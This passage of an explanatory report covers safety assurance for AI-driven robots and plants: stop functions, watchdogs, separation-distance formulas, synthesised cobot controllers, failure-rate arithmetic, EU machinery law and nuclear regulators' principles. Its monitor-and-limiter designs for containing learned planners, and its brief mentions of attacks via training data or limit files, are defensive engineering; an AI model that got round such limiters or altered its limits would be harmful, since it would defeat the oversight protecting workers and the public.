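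A stop can also leave the robot stuck. If it comes to rest 4 cm from a wall, it is still too close, so the interceptor cancels every command, including any command to reverse. Somebody then has to override the stop or fetch the robot from a radioactive room. Benjumea and colleagues recognise that stopping is not always safe, and say that a full safety argument would have to include recovery.

### One scanner for both systems

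The navigation system and the safety function use the same scanner and the same program to flatten its three-dimensional data into a horizontal scan. If an object is missing from that scan, the navigation system may drive towards it and the safety function will not stop the robot.

The VLP-16 can miss low objects close to the robot, for example, because its beams point at most 15 degrees below the horizontal. If the scanner is 50 cm above the floor, over the middle of the robot, its lowest beam is still about 40 cm above the floor at a point 5 cm beyond the front edge. If someone pushes a box 30 cm high into that space, every beam passes over it.

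The scan can also stop arriving. If the program that flattens the data freezes, the safety function receives no new distances and sends no stop signal, so the interceptor keeps forwarding commands, just as it would if the safety function had crashed or never started. A safer interceptor would forward commands only if it had recently received a message that the way was clear. A timer that stops the robot when such messages cease is called a watchdog, and Anderson and Dennis include watchdogs in their own design.

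A watchdog can't help with the low box, because the scans still arrive on time. Detecting the box requires a sensor with different blind spots. Anderson and Dennis describe a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. It identifies obstacles with a learned image classifier, which they consider too unreliable to support a safety claim. They add an independent ultrasonic or laser sensor, and either the classifier or the sensor can trigger avoidance. The robot can then avoid obstacles that only one of them detects, but this also causes more false alarms. On the Scout Mini, a second laser at the same height would miss the same box, while an ultrasonic sensor near the floor could detect it.

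### Whiskers and a relay

Anderson and Dennis also describe a much simpler stop for the pond robot. Flexible whiskers surround the robot, and when one touches something it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The device can't steer around an obstacle, but it is so simple that engineers can analyse it completely and estimate how often it will fail. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that it could be used now. They think a rule-based program could be ready in the medium term, once better verification tools exist.

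Whiskers on the Scout Mini would have to be longer than its stopping distance. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot would travel 1 cm if the switch and relay took 0.02 seconds to act, then another 6.3 cm while braking, again assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s². The relay would also have to apply a brake, because a wheeled robot can keep rolling without power. Low whiskers would touch the box that the laser missed, but they could pass under a pipe at scanner height.

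Benjumea and colleagues accept that a hardware cut-off could do everything their current safety function does. Hardware would probably be the better choice for this one requirement, since it needs neither the scanner nor the shared computer.

### Why start with one small requirement

The argument for software depends on a later goal. Benjumea and colleagues want the robot to be able to return to a door, which simple hardware can't make it do. They started with a stop to show that they could take one requirement from ordinary English to a working robot and trace it through every stage. This was sensible because changes such as "immediately" becoming "eventually", or a distance becoming an entry on a list, are much easier to find with one requirement than they would be with 40.

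Model checking should also become more useful as rules are added, because rules can conflict. Suppose the robot is 4 cm from a barrel when radiation rises above its limit. One rule requires it to stop and another requires it to leave. People may overlook such a conflict, but a model checker can find it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor already enforces rules that combine two activities, though only in simulation. When a robot carrying a box received a command to open its gripper while driving, the monitor rejected the command, applying a rule that whiskers could not enforce. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box.

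However, returning the robot to a door safely is harder than stopping it safely. Benjumea and colleagues suggest storing waypoints in the safety system for a verified, independent module to follow, but that module also needs the robot's position, which currently comes from the unverified navigation software. False alarms also become more serious, because an unnecessary drive across the room could cause the collision the safety function is meant to prevent, whereas an unnecessary stop usually just wastes time.

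## Industrial robot cells: safe distances, failure rates and machinery law

In a factory cell, a person and a robot arm may move towards each other, so the gap between them has to allow for both movements. When the nuclear inspection robot approached a wall, only the robot was moving. Engineers have a standard formula for this gap and standard ways to express how often a safety device may fail. Both predate today's learned planners, but the European Union has rewritten its machinery law partly with machine learning in mind.

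### How much room a walking person needs

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, defines a protective separation distance S. The arm must start to stop before the gap becomes smaller than S. In slightly simplified notation,

S = h × (t₁ + t₂) + r × t₁ + B + C + Z.

Here h is the person's speed, r is the arm's speed towards the person, t₁ is the reaction time before the brakes act, and t₂ is the time the arm then takes to stop. B is the arm's braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

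If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. If it brakes uniformly, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. Suppose also that the allowances C and Z add up to 0.3 metres. The table compares this arm with a slower one that stops in 0.1 seconds.

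| | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective distance | 1.19 m | 0.66 m |

Cutting the arm's speed by three-quarters reduces the safe distance by less than half, because the person's walking speed and the allowances stay the same.

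A cell can use both distances, slowing the arm when someone approaches and stopping it only if they keep coming. Because slowing takes time, if a person walks straight at the fast arm, the limiter has to start slowing it at about 1.42 metres for it to reach 0.25 metres a second before the gap shrinks to 0.66 metres. If the limiter doesn't act until 1.19 metres, it has to stop the arm completely.

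### A limit that ignores the planner

The calculation is the same whether a conventional program, a language model or a random number generator is driving the arm. If the limiter triggers a stop when the gap is 1.19 metres, the person and the arm together close the gap by 0.89 metres before the arm stops. The remaining 0.30 metres covers measurement errors and an outstretched hand.

This is the Simplex rule with a simple safe envelope, which contains every state where the gap is at least S. The fallback is to stop.

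The argument fails if the planner can move the arm faster than the speed used in the formula. At 2 metres a second, with the same braking rate, the protective distance is 2.22 metres. The limiter therefore has to enforce a maximum speed or recalculate S from the arm's actual speed, allowing for any acceleration during the reaction time. The person's speed is also an assumption, and someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds and reach the arm before it stopped.

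When the robot moves at 1 metre a second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance. If a slow vision model raised the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, the distance would grow to 2.49 metres, more than many cells have room for.

A good planner is still useful because every stop interrupts production. Orlandini, Foderaro and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI and Robotics*, describe planners that coordinate a robot's tasks with those of human workers, whose timing the software cannot control. Such a planner might send the arm to the far end of the bench when a worker is due at the near end. If the prediction is wrong, the limiter stops the arm and the factory loses a few seconds of production.

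### The 2025 robot standard

The rules on separation are now in ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, whose 2025 revision incorporates the formerly separate ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report). Part 2 covers speed and separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and minimum distances more generally in clause 5.8.9 (ISO, 2025). The physics of the example doesn't depend on the edition, but designers should take the allowances and default speeds from the 2025 text, not from the 2016 formula.

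According to IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, the new standard has three types of collaboration. A person can guide the arm by hand, the cell can monitor speed and separation, or the robot can limit its power and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066 had a fourth, in which the arm stops but stays powered while a person is in the shared space. The new standard instead lists a "monitored standstill" among its general safety functions.

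The revision also changes how reliable each safety function must be. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, published by the safety-sensor maker SICK, the old standard often required performance level d regardless of the robot or job, while the new one sets a level for each function according to its risk. Level d means a dangerous failure rate between one per million hours and one per ten million hours. According to IBF Solutions, very weak robots are now a separate class and usually need only level b, which allows almost one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

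### A controller with more than one response

Stopping a robot arm whenever someone comes near is safe, but it wastes time. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) that frequent conservative shutdowns and simplistic emergency stops limit how well people and robots work together. In the CSI:Cobot project at the universities of York and Sheffield, they designed a safety controller that chooses among several responses.

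They based it on a real cell at a British company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. The operator and the arm exchange parts at a workbench. The company already had a laser range finder that slowed or stopped the machines when someone approached the welder, and a light barrier that did so when someone reached across the bench. The researchers listed four hazardous situations and a response to each.

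| Situation | Response | Normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person and arm use the workbench together | Arm stops but stays powered, for example | After the person leaves the bench |
| Person reaches into the workbench while the arm is elsewhere | Arm limits its force if it brings a part to the bench | After the person leaves the bench |
| Person enters the guarded area while the arm or welder is active | Welder switches off, arm adjusts its speed to the distance, person gets a warning | After the person leaves the area |
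| Person is close to the welding spot while both machines are working | Welder switches off and arm stops | After the person leaves, with a reset procedure |

The University of Sheffield's *Planning* reduces the controller's job to four steps: recognise the event, switch to a safer mode, interact with the person, and return to work once the danger has passed. The controller is a limiter with several fallbacks. The last step addresses the inspection robot's problem that it could stop next to a wall and stay there.

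Restarting has its own risk, however. The project's earlier paper, *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020), required an intruder to leave the guarded area and acknowledge the warning before the machines restarted. The 2022 table drops the acknowledgement, which saves time but makes the controller rely entirely on its sensors to determine whether the area is empty. If two people walked in and the range finder stopped detecting one of them, the machines could restart beside that person.

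### How software chose the controller

The team used software to find the controller's rules instead of writing them by hand and then checking them. They described the cell as a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. A *policy* picks one action for every situation, so each policy contains a candidate controller. The software searched for a policy that met the safety requirements and did best on other measures, such as productivity and nuisance to the operator.

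Writing such a model by hand would be slow and error-prone. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) presents a tool that generates parts of it from a hazard analysis. The tool tracks whether each hazard is inactive, active or mitigated. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely each policy is to lead to an accident. The calculation can include sensor errors because the tool also allows for hazards that are active but undetected, for instance when the range finder is faulty.

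In an invented example of such a choice, someone enters the guarded area during welding. People who enter continue to the welder one time in ten, and the factory accepts at most five accidents per million entries.

| Response to the entry | Average time lost | Accidents per million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 60 s | 1 |
| Switch off the welder, slow the arm and warn the person | 16 s | 3 |
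| Only warn the person | 4 s | 40 |

The software discards the last response because it breaks the limit, then picks the second response because it loses less time than a full stop. The 16 seconds is a weighted average of 10 seconds for most entries and 70 seconds for those where the person continues to the welder.

The software can choose the wrong response if the numbers in the model are wrong. If people actually continue to the welder one time in five, the second response might cause six accidents per million entries. That is over the limit, so the software should have chosen a full stop.

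Assumptions about what can happen matter just as much. In one example, Gleirscher and Calinescu let the engineer state that a harsh collision can occur only after exactly two of three listed events. If one event were enough in the real cell, the model checker would never examine that path to a collision.

### From the model to running code

Gleirscher and colleagues translated the chosen controller into executable code and ran it in a digital twin of the cell. To check the translation, they tested the running code for some of the properties they had already proved about the model. They also ran randomised tests and measured how many of the possible states these reached. They report that the controller got more useful work out of the process while keeping a high level of freedom from accidents, and that it could resume normal work by itself after a hazard.

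The researchers used the digital twin because Covid-19 restrictions limited access to the laboratory that housed a physical replica of the cell. The simulated tests are good evidence that the controller's logic works, including the restart, but much weaker evidence of how often a real range finder misses a person or how long a worn arm takes to stop.

*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) deals more thoroughly with the gap between model and code that remained in the inspection robot's Python program. It derives a set of tests from the verified model. Code that passes all of them is correct, provided that certain assumptions about the implementation hold. To see whether the tests were strict enough, the researchers inserted faults into the code and checked that the tests caught every fault that changed its behaviour. These tests cover only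 the controller, so further tests are needed of the robot, the welder and the people around them together.

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) later used the method to design a controller for a mobile robot that works next to an operator in another cell, a manufacturing prototype.

### One miss in a thousand

Simple failure rates show why engineers put the safety claim on the limiter and not on the planner. Suppose a learned planner proposes one unsafe movement per 100 hours, and the limiter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the proposals, dangerous movements occur at a rate of

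1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour,

or once in about 11 years of continuous operation. Without the limiter, the planner would have to be 1,000 times better to achieve the same rate.

Evidence for the limiter is also much faster to collect, because engineers can create unsafe commands on purpose. If the limiter missed one in 1,000, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping 3,000 in a row. A team that stages one test a minute and sees no misses can therefore support the claim that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence, in 50 hours. Waiting for the planner to produce 3,000 unsafe proposals would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

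The staged tests have to resemble real demands, though. A limiter that stops the arm in 3,000 tests where someone walks in through the door may still fail to stop it for a person crouching behind the bench.

Testing the whole cell without separating its parts takes much longer. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT).

For a rate of one failure per million hours, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours falls to 5 per cent when T reaches ln(20) × 1,000,000, or about 3 million hours. One cell running continuously would need 342 years without a failure. A hundred identical cells could do it in about three and a half years, but a single failure would raise the total required to about 4.7 million hours. A new version of the planner would arguably restart the count, and most factories will want to update a learned planner more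 often than once every few years.

### When one fault disables both

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the planner and the limiter fail independently. Suppose 1 per cent of the unsafe proposals come from a fault that also blinds the limiter, such as dirt on a camera that both use. The rate becomes

1/100 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00011 per hour.

That is one dangerous movement in about 9,100 hours, or roughly one a year, 11 times as often as before. The shared fault causes 91 per cent of these movements.

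A better limiter would hardly help, because even if it missed only one in a million of the other proposals, the cell would still have a dangerous movement about every 10,000 hours. Giving the limiter its own sensor, which the inspection robot also lacked, would help much more. The 50 hours of staged tests would probably not reveal the problem, because a careful team cleans the cameras before it starts.

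IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, handles a similar problem with a *beta factor*, the share of failures that affect several supposedly redundant channels at once. Engineers usually estimate it by scoring the design on questions such as how well its channels are separated and how much their technology differs. Shared faults are normally too rare to count directly, so the beta factor may be the least certain number in the calculation, even though it can have the largest effect on the result.

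### Rare and frequent demands

IEC 61508 measures the reliability of a safety function differently depending on how often the function has to act. If it is needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or works continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. Both measures are divided into four *safety integrity levels*.

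| Level | Rare demands: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The reason for the split is easiest to see with hardware that stays broken after it fails. Suppose a relay fails once in 500 years on average, and nobody notices until the annual test. Each failure disables it for about half a year, so it is out of action for a thousandth of the time. With one demand every ten years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years.

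Now suppose a demand comes every 100 hours. The first one arrives within days of the relay's failure, long before the annual test, so nearly every relay failure leads to an accident. The accident rate is then about one in 500 years. It depends almost entirely on the relay's failure rate, and the annual test makes almost no difference.

The learned planner in the earlier example makes about 88 unsafe proposals a year, so its limiter belongs in the frequent column. A factory that adds such a planner to an existing cell could overlook this. A stop function certified for rare demands may have been adequate behind a conventional program that almost never triggered it, but with the new planner the factory would have to reassess the same hardware on a different measure.

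### AI inside a safety function

The planner in these examples is outside the safety function. Some manufacturers would like to put AI inside the safety function, for instance as a learned detector of people in the cell. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts such systems by how they use AI and by how well existing methods can assure the technology.

The report classifies AI by use, distinguishing AI that takes part in a safety function from AI that developers use to design one, AI that can affect one only indirectly, and AI that engineers have fully separated from it. Its example of an indirect effect is an increase in how often the safety function has to act. A learned planner behind a limiter fits this description well, so the planner's quality still matters. If a new version makes ten times as many unsafe proposals and the limiter misses the same share, the limiter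 will let through ten times as many dangerous movements.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that give the needed assurance. Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods are known. A short decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in class I, while a large neural network that detects people would be in class II at best. The report also describes using a supervising function to keep an AI component within safe limits, as in the robot cell.

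A technical report provides information but doesn't set requirements. ISO and IEC's successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of use. Until industry has experience with such requirements, a manufacturer that puts a neural network inside a safety function has to develop much of the argument that it is safe on its own.

### European machinery law from January 2027

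The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machinery with such a system built in, but only in respect of that system. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess everything on this list.

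Ordinary devices that detect people, and the logic units that act on their signals, are on a different list. Manufacturers can generally assess these themselves if they follow suitable harmonised standards, which are European standards the law recognises as a way to comply. Keeping machine learning out of the limiter may therefore let a company avoid an outside assessment, which is a commercial reason to leave it out in addition to the failure rates.

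The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only software that keeps learning after the sale, or it could also cover a neural network trained before the sale and unchanged since. A learned person detector with fixed weights would need an independent assessment under the broader reading, but perhaps not under the narrower one. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with an assessment body before designing the product.

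Other requirements apply to machinery with self-evolving behaviour that works with some autonomy, even if the learned part is outside the safety function. They come close to requiring both a transparent plan and constrained execution:

- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".
- Its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space.
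- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings, even during learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot arm that learned that the workers in one factory walk slowly could not simply lower the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and move closer to them.

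For software that performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years. Investigators could use both to check whether an accident followed an update. The one-year record need not include the planner's proposals, so a factory that wants to count the unsafe ones would have to log them as well.

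CSI:Cobot's controller resumes work when its sensors find the area empty. This automatic restart might need special attention because the regulation generally allows a machine to restart after a stop only when someone deliberately operates a control. A manufacturer would have to show that one of the rule's exceptions covers the controller.

The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for, or used in, a nuclear installation if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators have their own requirements for this machinery.

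### How the 2026 amendment changes the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes most of this overlap. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the regulation's date of entry into force as 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, machine manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

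The European Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for AI exist under the machinery regulation, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. For up to 18 months after January 2027, however, a new machine may have to meet only the machinery regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour.

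The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act, which affects whether a planner is high-risk. AI used only to optimise performance or automate work is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A manufacturer could argue that a bad proposal from the planner endangers nobody, because a separate limiter stops the arm. An authority could reply that the limiter misses one bad proposal in 1,000, or that the limiter and planner rely on the same camera. The definition sets no failure rate below which the manufacturer's argument succeeds, so evidence of the limiter's reliability and independence could also help decide how the law treats the planner.

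## What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada have published principles for AI, whereas European machinery law gives robot makers a list of requirements. The regulators expect the company that runs a plant to show that the plant will stay safe. The company can claim either that the AI is reliable or that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. The second claim is much easier to support for a large learned model, but it still takes a good deal of evidence.

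### Four kinds of AI system

The main joint statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one regulator accepts a system, the others may still want their own assessment. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time that regulators from different countries had worked together on such principles.

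The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without a person. The second measure draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which has four levels of autonomy. At the first two, insight and collaboration, the AI assists or augments human decision-making. At the third, operation, the AI decides under human supervision. At the fourth, full autonomy, it works with little or no human intervention.

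| | A person decides, with help from AI | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1, such as searching old maintenance records | Region 2, such as cooling an office building on the site |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3, such as helping to design a protection system | Region 4, such as controlling or protecting the reactor |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in how much time a person has to verify the AI's output. In region 3, someone can verify it before acting on it, while in region 4 a person may be able to verify it in principle but not quickly enough. Some advisory software therefore belongs in region 4. In the simulated pump failure, NAMAC only recommended an action, but an operator would have had less than a minute to check the recommendation, which is too little time to do more than follow it.

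Even a system with no apparent connection to safety can add risk. The three regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

### What the NRC has done since

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had its guidance checked for places where AI might not fit. The final report appeared in October 2024, according to the NRC's earlier web page on AI. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, counts 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps, which fall into eight categories. One category is "implied manual actions", where a guide seems to assume that a person will do the job. Another concerns the control room. Some guides describe how to keep its air breathable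 and its radiation low, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If a plant ran itself, the guidance might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, calls the regulations themselves "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". By September 2025, his working group had compared nine regulatory options and preferred various kinds of guidance, including one universal guide for AI. Its four least preferred options were writing new rules, doing nothing, relying on industry standards and revising the old guides one by one.

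Dennis acknowledges that flexible rules have a drawback. Without guidance, neither the applicant nor the NRC's reviewer can easily tell whether a submission is complete. A company could spend a year testing its neural network and then learn that the reviewer wanted evidence about the valve the network controls. Dennis therefore recommends meeting early and sharing drafts before a formal application.

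The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held another public workshop on 15 September 2026, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (2026). The page has that title because an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", though the technology is the same. The agency's latest strategy, which Flanders introduces in *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, covers the NRC's own use of AI, not AI in reactors.

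### Trying out a safety case before it counts

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a possible use of AI before anyone applies for permission. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) piloted one with the Environment Agency and published the results in 2023. The pilot considered two hypothetical uses of AI, one for the structural integrity of a plant and the other for decommissioning robots.

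The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency followed with an international version, a project called RegLab. Its first cycle, described in Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), examined AI for monitoring nuclear plants in real time. The participants developed a use case and a mock case for safety, security, safeguards (controls on nuclear material) and environmental protection.

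A mock case can reveal which arguments a regulator finds weak before a company pays for the real system, but it can't show that the system works, because the plant is hypothetical and the evidence may be too.

### Who may move the controls

Under long-standing US rules, only a licensed operator may manipulate a reactor's controls, with exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and people may use other equipment that may affect reactivity or power only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

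The rules govern people and do not mention learned software. Many reactors already adjust some rods automatically, so on a plain reading the rules do not forbid a learned controller. But a licensed person must be present and remain responsible, which is hard to reconcile with running a reactor from another state. In the PUR-1 test, the software in Idaho moved only an auxiliary rod.

Two sets of rules from 2026 loosen this arrangement for new reactors. The first, Part 53, covers advanced reactors and took effect on 29 April, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It allows some plants to use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences from the NRC. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* adds that the rule allows for smaller crews and remote operation.

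The other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Proposed Part 57*, would cover microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. It would let applicants include design features and operating programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The NRC took comments until 15 June 2026 and asked specifically about remote and autonomous operation.

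To qualify, a reactor may contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, whereas a large power reactor holds roughly 100 tonnes of fuel. A person at the site boundary must also receive no more than 1 rem from an accident, about three years' worth of natural background radiation in the United States. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two ways to demonstrate this, one assuming a hypothetical worst accident and the other assuming the worst credible accident, which excludes anything physically unrealistic.

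The choice of method could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a learned controller can withdraw rods, stop a pump and open a valve. An applicant using the first method could assume that the controller does all three at the worst moment. If the dose is still below 1 rem, the public's safety hardly depends on how good the controller is. An applicant using the second method might call that combination unrealistic, which would be reasonable for three unrelated mechanical faults but much less so for three commands from one program.

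### Claiming that the AI is reliable

A company that relies on the AI itself needs some idea of how often the AI will fail. The three regulators say there is currently no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that if testing isn't enough, engineers need to understand or control the AI's inner workings. But in practice, nobody can formally verify a neural network with many parameters, so the company would have to choose a simpler kind of AI or restrict what it learns, and might lose much of the benefit of using AI.

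*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) distinguishes conventional machine-learning programs from language models. Engineers can, to some extent, check that a conventional program always gives the same output for the same input, and then treat it much like other software. Language models are harder to trust because they can invent things. A model that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but nuclear process control needs failure rates nearer one in a million. Repeatability is only a partial answer, because a program can make the same mistake every time.

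### Claiming that the plant is safe whatever the AI does

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has moved from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" and should move back. Bye similarly argues that in nuclear plants, the safety claim may rest on traditional systems if they can contain the consequences of a failure. In their joint paper, the regulators are sympathetic to this approach and suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI's inputs and outputs, so that people trust the wider architecture rather than the AI component.

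Winther and Fredriksen work through two versions of such an upgrade, both close to the Simplex architecture. The plant's old controller is the fallback, and a monitor switches between it and the AI based on the plant's state.

In the first version, the plant also has an independent protection system, and the company has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. If the AI performs badly, the monitor usually switches control to the old controller before the protection system has to act.

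The second version has no independent protection system, so the monitor and the old controller have to keep the plant safe by themselves. The company must then prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the plant is leaving its defined bounds and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from there.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

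The old controller's past record is weak evidence for the second claim. It may have run for twenty years without trouble, but it probably spent nearly all that time near normal conditions. Under the new arrangement, it takes over only when the AI has already brought the plant close to a limit, so engineers have to test how well it recovers from those states. The first claim fails if the plant can change faster than the monitor can switch.

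A simple protective system isn't available everywhere. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane without AI by following a cable buried in the road. That would work on a factory floor, but every public road would need a cable. Nuclear plants suit the approach better because their designers decide where the pipes and sensors go.

### What the second claim still needs

Bye mentions a learned controller that kept the liquid in a chemical plant's tank at the right level, a job unsuited to a conventional controller. Suppose a nuclear plant wants to use a similar controller for a water tank. The controller can set the inlet valve anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent open. If the water rises too high, a float switch closes a second valve.

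The switch must be independent of the controller, and checks of that independence should cover maintenance as well as shared sensors and power supplies. Bye warns that maintenance mistakes can leave hidden faults in a plant. Another AI program that schedules maintenance can weaken the protection by repeatedly postponing the switch's annual test, even with no connection to the tank.

The limits must also be complete. A range of 20 to 60 per cent doesn't restrict how fast the valve may move. The controller could swing it from one end to the other every few seconds until the pipes shook or the valve wore out, and every command would be within the limits. Testing might never reveal this, because the AI might not behave that way in the tests. Engineers have to find the missing limit by asking what the valve could do to the plant.

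Winther and Fredriksen treat an AI that keeps triggering the protection as a problem of reliability, not safety, as long as the protection is independent. This is a little too generous, because more demands on the switch mean more overflows, as with the limiter in the robot cell. The safety case should therefore state how many demands a year are tolerable and what the operators will do if there are more. Switching the AI off would be a sensible default.

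An intruder could attack the tank through the water-level readings, the file that stores the valve limits, or the data used to train the controller. The three regulators single out training data as a new way to alter a system's behaviour. The limits should therefore be stored where neither the AI nor anyone who can update it can change them.

The last problem is that the AI may change. Winther and Fredriksen would allow it to keep learning while it runs, because their safety argument treats it as a black box. The joint paper warns that when a system changes, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete. Both points are right, but they apply to different parts of the safety case. If the limits are safe for every possible command, they remain safe after retraining. But the estimate of how often the float switch will have to act may no longer hold, because the new version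 could behave quite differently. The company should freeze the limits and the monitor, try each new version without letting it move the valve, and keep the old version ready.

Even with this evidence, Bye concludes that AI should not run safety systems or enter the control loop without human oversight and control. Designers always make some assumptions that turn out to be false, and somebody has to deal with the consequences. Bye leaves room for exceptions where the worst accident would do little harm, such as a small reactor in a very remote place or on the Moon. The joint paper raises the questions of how a person will know when to intervene, how control passes from the AI to that person, and when control may return to the AI.

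### A robot arm in a glovebox

A project at the University of York shows where limits on an AI may not be enough. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to handle objects inside a glovebox, a sealed container with built-in gloves through which workers normally handle radioactive material. The project received funding through RAICo, a British collaboration on robotics and AI whose members include Sellafield Ltd and the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

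The researchers built a replica without radioactive material. It had an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, two 3D cameras, 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a makeshift glass wall that could interfere with the cameras. They also recreated it in a simulator, where practice runs were far cheaper.

They first analysed how the arm and its software could fail and how serious each failure would be. From this they derived safety requirements. The arm has to classify objects correctly, put them in the right place, handle them safely, finish its tasks and leave the glovebox intact. They assumed that nobody would correct the arm by hand, and they gave the autonomous system full responsibility for safety.

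Under that assumption, a lot depends on the learned controller. A separate limit on the arm's force could help protect the glovebox wall, but it wouldn't catch a pellet placed in the wrong container, because the force readings would look normal. An independent check would have to measure a property of the object, for instance with a scale or a radiation detector at each container. If no such measurement can distinguish the objects, the company has to show that the AI classifies them reliably enough.

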